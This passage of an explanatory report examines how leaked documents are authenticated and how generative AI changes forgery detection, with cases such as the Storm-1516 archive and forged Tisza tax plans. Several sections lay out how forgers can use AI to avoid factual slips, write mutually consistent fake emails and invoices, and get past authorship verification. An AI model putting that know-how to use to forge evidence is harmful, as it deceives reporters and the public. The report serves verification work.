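Web pages are harder to verify. A browser and a website encrypt their traffic with keys they both hold, so a visitor could forge a record of their own session, and a saved page proves nothing to anyone else. The Venezuelan code has the same weakness. TLSNotary, another open-source project, deals with it by splitting the visitor's key with a second computer, called a notary. Neither has the whole key while the page is loading, so the visitor can't invent the page, and the notary sees only encrypted data. The visitor can then prove selected parts of the page and keep the rest hidden.

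This might have helped the volunteer who gave Micah Lee her Twitter password so that he could see her WikiLeaks messages. She could have proved what Twitter's server sent her without giving up her password. But she would have needed access to the account when she made the proof, because the method can't authenticate a page saved earlier. The checker must also trust the notary not to collude with the visitor, unless the checker is the notary. A newsroom could be the notary, but the source would have to be in contact with it while the page loaded.

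Newsrooms do not appear to have relied on either tool for a major leak. Sources have to install unfamiliar software, possibly on a computer their employer monitors, and editors have to explain to readers why a file of numbers proves that a sentence is real.

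## Which checks caught the forgeries, and which AI editing weakens

The known forgeries in leaks were exposed by simple means, usually because somebody found a second record of the same fact. Nobody is known to have exposed one with a ring signature or a zero-knowledge proof. The table compares seven of these forgeries. Times are counted from the day the forgery became public or, for the Clearstream lists and the report sent to Rachel Maddow, from the day it reached its intended reader.

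| Forgery | What somebody falsified | What exposed it | Time taken | What the public had seen by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearstream lists, 2004 | Names added to account rows | Inquiries that found no such accounts | 19 months | Accusations against Sarkozy and business leaders |
| Open Society Foundations papers, 2015 | Names and grants added | Unaltered copies on DC Leaks | 9 months | The altered papers, which few people noticed |
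| David Satter's report, 2016 | Ten articles added, Radio Liberty cut | Satter's own copy | 7 months | Russian state media stories about a CIA plot |
| Macron's "offshore account", 2017 | A whole contract and fax | A company register and the bank's real contact details | Days | A 4chan post and a hint from Le Pen on television |
| NSA report sent to Maddow, 2017 | All the text | An unmasked name and the published report it was copied from | 4 weeks | Nothing |
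| Pentagon slide, 2023 | Two death tolls | An older copy on a gaming server | 2 days | The altered slide on Telegram |
| Letter to Larry Nassar, released 2025 | A whole letter | The postmark and return address | Hours | News reports that treated it as real |

The long delays came mainly from waiting for records, not from the difficulty of the checks. Elias Groll could compare the foundations' papers only after DC Leaks published its copies, and the judge in the Clearstream affair had to wait for authorities abroad. The Pentagon slide and the Nassar letter were exposed quickly because the records to compare them with were already available, on a gaming server and in the FBI's own files. AI can speed up reading and comparing, but it can't shorten the wait for somebody else's records.

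The cases also differ in who held those records. Satter and the Justice Department had a stake in whether the documents were forged, while the people on the gaming server did not. Only Maddow's staff finished their checks before anyone published the forgery, and theirs was the only case where the forger sent the document to a newsroom instead of posting it.

The table can include only forgeries that someone has found, so it is good evidence that these checks can work, but not of how often they do. Forgeries with no second copy and no other party who could contradict them presumably still pass as genuine. The nine re-saved spreadsheets in the Macron archive may or may not be among them.

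### What generative editing changes

Errors in language and layout, such as the misspellings and odd spacing that Maddow's staff noticed, lose most of their value as clues because AI models rarely make them. None of the seven exposures depended on such errors. But they often make a reader suspicious, and without them fewer people will look for a second copy.

AI makes factual errors easier for forgers to avoid. The letter to Nassar gave the wrong name for the jail, and the fake Macron fax gave the wrong postal code for the bank. A forger with an AI model can look up both in seconds. Agreement with public facts was never strong evidence that a document is genuine, and it is now weaker. Agreement with facts that a forger could not look up, such as the social media post that matched one of Micah Lee's patient records, is as strong evidence as before.

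The hardest case for an examiner is a real page or picture with one detail changed. Henk van Ess, a verification expert, calls these "hybrid AI" images, such as a photograph in which only the badge on a soldier's uniform is false. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *When seeing is no longer believing*, a digest of interviews by Columbia Journalism Review, quotes his view that reporters who rely only on detectors, or only on old-fashioned detective work, will probably fail. The detector tests support his warning about detectors, but his warning about detective work is too pessimistic for documents, because such work exposed every forgery in the table.

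Metadata was always editable, so generative editing changes little about it. Metadata was decisive only in the Maddow case, where the creation times matched.

Reference copies remain useful because a comparison depends on the contents of the two copies, not on how realistic either looks. But AI also makes it easier to fabricate a supporting copy, so reporters will need to ask when a second copy first appeared and who has held it since. The copy on the gaming server was convincing partly because it was a month older than the altered one.

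The issuer's records are as hard for an outsider to reach as before. A dishonest issuer can now produce convincing paperwork more easily, so an unsupported answer from an institution with something to hide deserves even less trust than Clearstream's did in 2004. Outside records can disappear or become unreliable. Abu-Fadel reports that the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026, and that Google Earth briefly let users generate fake satellite views. Losses like these could hurt verification more than better forgeries do.

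A digital signature depends on a secret key, so better writing and better images don't help anyone fake a signature. The threats are stolen keys, short keys and advances in codebreaking.

### Imitating a person's writing

Examiners sometimes check whether a disputed text sounds like its supposed author. Software can do this by measuring habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use small words or particular punctuation. Authorship verification compares the disputed text with known writing and estimates whether one person wrote both. Authorship attribution picks the most likely writer from a list of candidates.

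Recent studies disagree about whether AI can defeat these tests. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) used both kinds, among other methods, and found that language models still struggled to imitate ordinary people's style from samples of their writing. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports a similar result. According to a summary in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors* (2026), Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate particular people under several kinds of prompt, and the imitations did not get past established verification systems. The latter paper also cites 2025 work in which more strategic attacks, using open-source models, succeeded in up to 78% of impersonation attempts.

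The two results are compatible because simply asking a model to write like somebody is a weaker attack than using a method built to beat the test. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failure is poor evidence about the models a forger could use now. A leak also makes detection harder, because it may contain thousands of the victim's messages for a model to imitate.

Suppose an editor thinks there is a 10% chance that an email is forged, and the test accepts 95% of the person's genuine emails and 78% of the forger's imitations. If the email passes, the chance of forgery falls only to about 8%. If it fails, the chance rises to about 33%, which is enough to justify looking further but not to print an accusation.

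Those figures apply to invented texts of reasonable length. Authorship tests are nearly useless on a genuine document that has been edited. Say a minister uses "however" 12 times in every 10,000 words and her colleagues use it 4 times. In 5,000 words, she would use it about 6 times and a colleague about 2. An added sentence of 20 words would probably not contain the word, whoever wrote it. Real tests combine many such habits, but a sentence still contains too few of them. A test of the whole document would attribute it to the minister, since she wrote nearly all of it.

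### Many forgeries that agree with one another

An invented email used to stand out because nobody replied to it or quoted it. A forger can now have a model write the replies, calendar entry, minutes and invoice, all with matching dates and sums. Someone who searches the cache for files that support the forged email will find them. This weakens a check that most reporters make by habit, and that made sense when each supporting file took the forger an evening to make.

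But each new forgery must also agree with facts outside the cache. Suppose every invented message contains two details that the forger has to guess, such as who was in the office that day, and each guess has a 90% chance of being right. A single message has an 81% chance of containing no mistakes, but the chance that thirty messages contain none is about 1 in 560. A reporter who can check only ten of the sixty details, chosen at random, still has a 65% chance of finding a mistake.

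This assumes that the guesses are independent and that somebody has the outside records. A forger can guess less often by staying close to facts already in the stolen files, and can avoid checkable mistakes by leaving out checkable details. But a message without those details is less useful to the forger, because an accusation needs a payment, a meeting or an order, and each of those involves somebody else.

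Signatures also work better against a group of forgeries than against one. About 45% of the messages in Epstein's inbox from 2013 to 2022 verified. If each message verified independently at that rate, thirty genuine messages would all fail about once in 60 million times. But the messages in a thread pass or fail together because they come from the same few servers. A run of failures therefore suggests forgery only if those servers signed their other mail at the time.

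A larger set of forgeries also involves more people who might disprove it. If twelve officials supposedly received the emails, any one of them may have kept a mailbox that shows the emails never arrived.

### Reading a whole cache for contradictions

Checkers can use AI too. A cache of 20,000 files with 500 words each holds ten million words. One person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work, and would forget the first files before reaching the last. There are also nearly 200 million pairs of files that might contradict each other. The loan reviewers whom Ren and colleagues tested missed nearly all the conflicts between separate files, though each had only one applicant's papers to read.

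A language model can go through every file and list the names, dates, places and sums it mentions, with the file number beside each. Ordinary software can then sort the list and find files that put the same person in two cities on one day. Older programs could already do this with tables, but language models can also do it with letters, chats and badly scanned minutes, where the same meeting may appear as "Tuesday" in one file and "the 14th" in another.

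A reporter can check each conflict the model reports by opening the two files, and will see within a minute if the model misread a date or made up the conflict. A detector's score of 0.4 can't be checked this way. Conflicts the model missed are the more serious failure, because they give the reporter no result to check.

Most contradictions in a genuine cache will be innocent, since people misremember, reschedule and circulate drafts. If one genuine file in fifty conflicts with another, a search of 20,000 files will turn up about 400 innocent conflicts alongside any forgeries. It makes more sense to start with the 50 documents that a series of articles relies on and use the model to find everything in the cache that bears on each. At the same rate, only about one of the 50 would raise an innocent conflict, and the reporters would have to read the surrounding files anyway.

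A contradiction between files does not show which file is false, and forgeries written to fit the cache will not produce one. The model's list still helps with those forgeries, because it gives reporters every outside fact they could test. Running the model on the newsroom's own computers is safer, because uploading a cache gives another company a copy of material that may identify the source.

### The Storm-1516 archive

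A leak from November 2026 shows how two newsrooms now handle such material. On 10 November, hackers published data from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy living in Russia. He helped run Storm-1516, a Russian disinformation campaign that used fake news sites and manipulated videos to interfere in Germany's 2025 election. The German newsroom CORRECTIV and The Insider, a Russian outlet in exile, had seen the data before it was published.

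*„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes how CORRECTIV checked a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop, which an anonymous source had given its reporters access to. It contained chats, emails, documents, photographs and browser data, but the source said it was incomplete. The reporters checked samples and compared them with other data as far as they could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the reconstruction.

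That confirmation is the best of these checks, because the sender had a copy outside the hackers' control, but it authenticates only one email. The samples are evidence against an invented archive but not against a few planted files. The reconstruction adds some uncertainty, because whoever assembled it could have left things out or changed them. CORRECTIV was right to print the source's warning that the data was incomplete, because readers need it to judge any conversation that seems to break off.

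Some of the contents could be checked much more firmly. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that an associate of Dougan's regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. As with the Clearstream accounts, a payment should have left a record at another company. Other messages are easier to invent. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), which tells the story from The Insider's side, reports that Dougan wrote to friends about an October 2024 Washington Post article on his work with Russian military intelligence. Anyone who had read the article could have written such a message.

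The archive also shows that a leaked file can contain AI-made text and still be genuine. Dougan had built a program that used AI to spread false articles in large numbers, and the archive includes a simulation of it. A detector might correctly flag the articles in these files as AI-made, but the files would still be genuine evidence of what he did. A genuine message can also contain false claims. Lyndell reports that Dougan claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the hacker persona that published the Democrats' files in 2016.

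Nobody has publicly shown that this archive, or any leak in the table, contains a file edited with AI. There does not yet seem to be a well-documented case anywhere of an AI-edited file planted among genuine stolen ones. This is weak reassurance, because most of the leaks in the table predate the tools and an undetected edit would not appear in the public record.

### The tax plans attributed to Hungary's Tisza party

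The closest cases to a documented political use are two papers from Hungary, neither of which came from a genuine leak. In the summer of 2025 the news site Index published an unsigned article about a memorandum, dated 17 July, that proposed higher income taxes and supposedly came from the economic cabinet of Tisza, then the main opposition party. Telex's *Orbán announces national consultation on Tisza’s supposed “leaked tax plans”* (2025) reports that the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, then announced a national consultation on the plans, in which the government sends voters a questionnaire.

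In November Index published a second unsigned article, about an economic programme of some 600 pages. *Brutal HUF 1300bn Austerity Plan* (2025), in the pro-government newspaper Magyar Nemzet, said that several signatures authenticated the programme's chapters. These were marks on a page, which anybody can copy, not digital signatures. Orbán's official website, in *Tisza’s austerity package released*, presented all 600 pages as Tisza's plan.

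Tisza denied both papers at once, but, as with Clearstream's denial, a guilty party would have done the same. The courts took months to rule. XpatLoop's *Index Lied* (2025) reports that the party's leader, Péter Magyar, announced in November that a court had found against Index, Magyar Nemzet and the tabloid Ripost over the memorandum. Index's own case took longer. Daily News Hungary's *Court ruling deals further blow to Fidesz campaign, Tisza leader Magyar claims* reports that a court first treated the article as opinion, an appeal court overturned this in December, and a repeat hearing ordered a correction. The economic cabinet named as the memorandum's author did not exist.

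A court also ruled that the 600 pages had no connection with Tisza. Daily News Hungary reports that the documents lacked official markings and described the party's internal structure wrongly. Index published its correction in small print at the bottom of the page, when Magyar had won the election and was about to become prime minister.

The evidence that AI was involved is weaker. Magyar said the court had established that an AI had "hallucinated" some of the references, citing works that did not exist. He was on the winning side of the case, and it is unclear from the report of his words whether the references were in the programme or in the article about it. People also invent references without AI. It is plausible that someone generated much of the programme with AI, since 600 pages are a lot to write by hand for a hoax, but the courts firmly established only that it was not Tisza's.

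The programme's length made it look like the work of a real policy team. It also gave the party hundreds of pages in which to find mistakes, the general weakness of large forgeries. Finding the mistakes did not help voters much, because the campaign had used the papers for months before a final ruling.

### What a false denial earns

Tisza's claim of forgery was true, but people embarrassed by genuine documents can make the same claim, and several experiments have measured how much it helps them. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the largest set, five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments the politician then either gave no response or falsely called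 the story misleading. One version of the false claim stressed that nobody can know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents.

When participants had read about the scandal, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician, on average by 0.17 standard deviations for the first and 0.21 for the second. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. A false denial also led to more support than an apology.

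Video was much harder to deny. Only one of four tests with video found a significant gain. It was 0.14 standard deviations, and it occurred when the politician blamed opponents shortly after the 2022 elections.

False denials did not consistently reduce belief that the politician had made the remark. In the fifth experiment, 44% of participants who read no denial believed the politician had made it, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read one of the two false denials. The earlier experiments asked about belief less clearly and found mixed effects or none, yet support for the politician still rose. Some people may welcome a reason to forgive a politician. If so, a valid signature on the document would not remove all the benefit of a false denial, though the weak results for video suggest that strong evidence reduces it.

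Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a larger effect with video. In a German-language online study in early 2024, 182 people watched genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and were told of an allegation that the speaker was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake, and rated the politician's leadership from 1 to 7. The two politicians averaged 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

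Nobody in this study saw the video without a response, so the gap may come partly from the apology, which confirmed the allegation. The researchers' own analysis supports this, since participants' belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the advantage. The sample was also small, young and mostly students. Schiff and colleagues' results are a better guide to how much more a denial helps than silence.

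A third experiment tested the reverse case, in which an innocent politician faces a fake scandal. The Social Science Research Council summarises this 2025 study by Viorela Dan, which had 2,085 participants. Fake videos did substantial damage to the politician's reputation, and text-only fakes did not. Together, the experiments suggest that forged text does little to damage a reputation and that guilty people can easily deny genuine text. Forged documents may then do more harm by making genuine ones easier to deny than by being believed. But none of these experiments tested a document inside a leak, where the genuine files around a fake make it more credible than a news story on its own.

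A denial can also help without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, includes the example of a commander who responds to a video of himself giving an unlawful order by saying that somebody cloned his voice. The claim may have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it. Macron's colleagues benefited similarly in 2017, when their vague warning about fakes had to hold up only until voting ended on Sunday evening.

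Wider use of signatures will change who can benefit from a denial. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability a reasonable observer assigns to a genuine unsigned recording being fake. Suppose one damaging document in ten is forged. If nobody signs anything, the observer gives each document a 10% chance of being forged. If issuers come to sign 80% of genuine documents, and forgers can't sign theirs, the chance for an unsigned one rises to 36%. At 95%, it reaches 69%.

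This calculation doesn't hold for leaked documents, because genuine ones so often lose their signatures when they are leaked. A missing signature makes a leaked document hardly more suspicious, so the chance that it is forged is still close to 10%. A politician who wants to dismiss a genuine leak will quote the 69% anyway.
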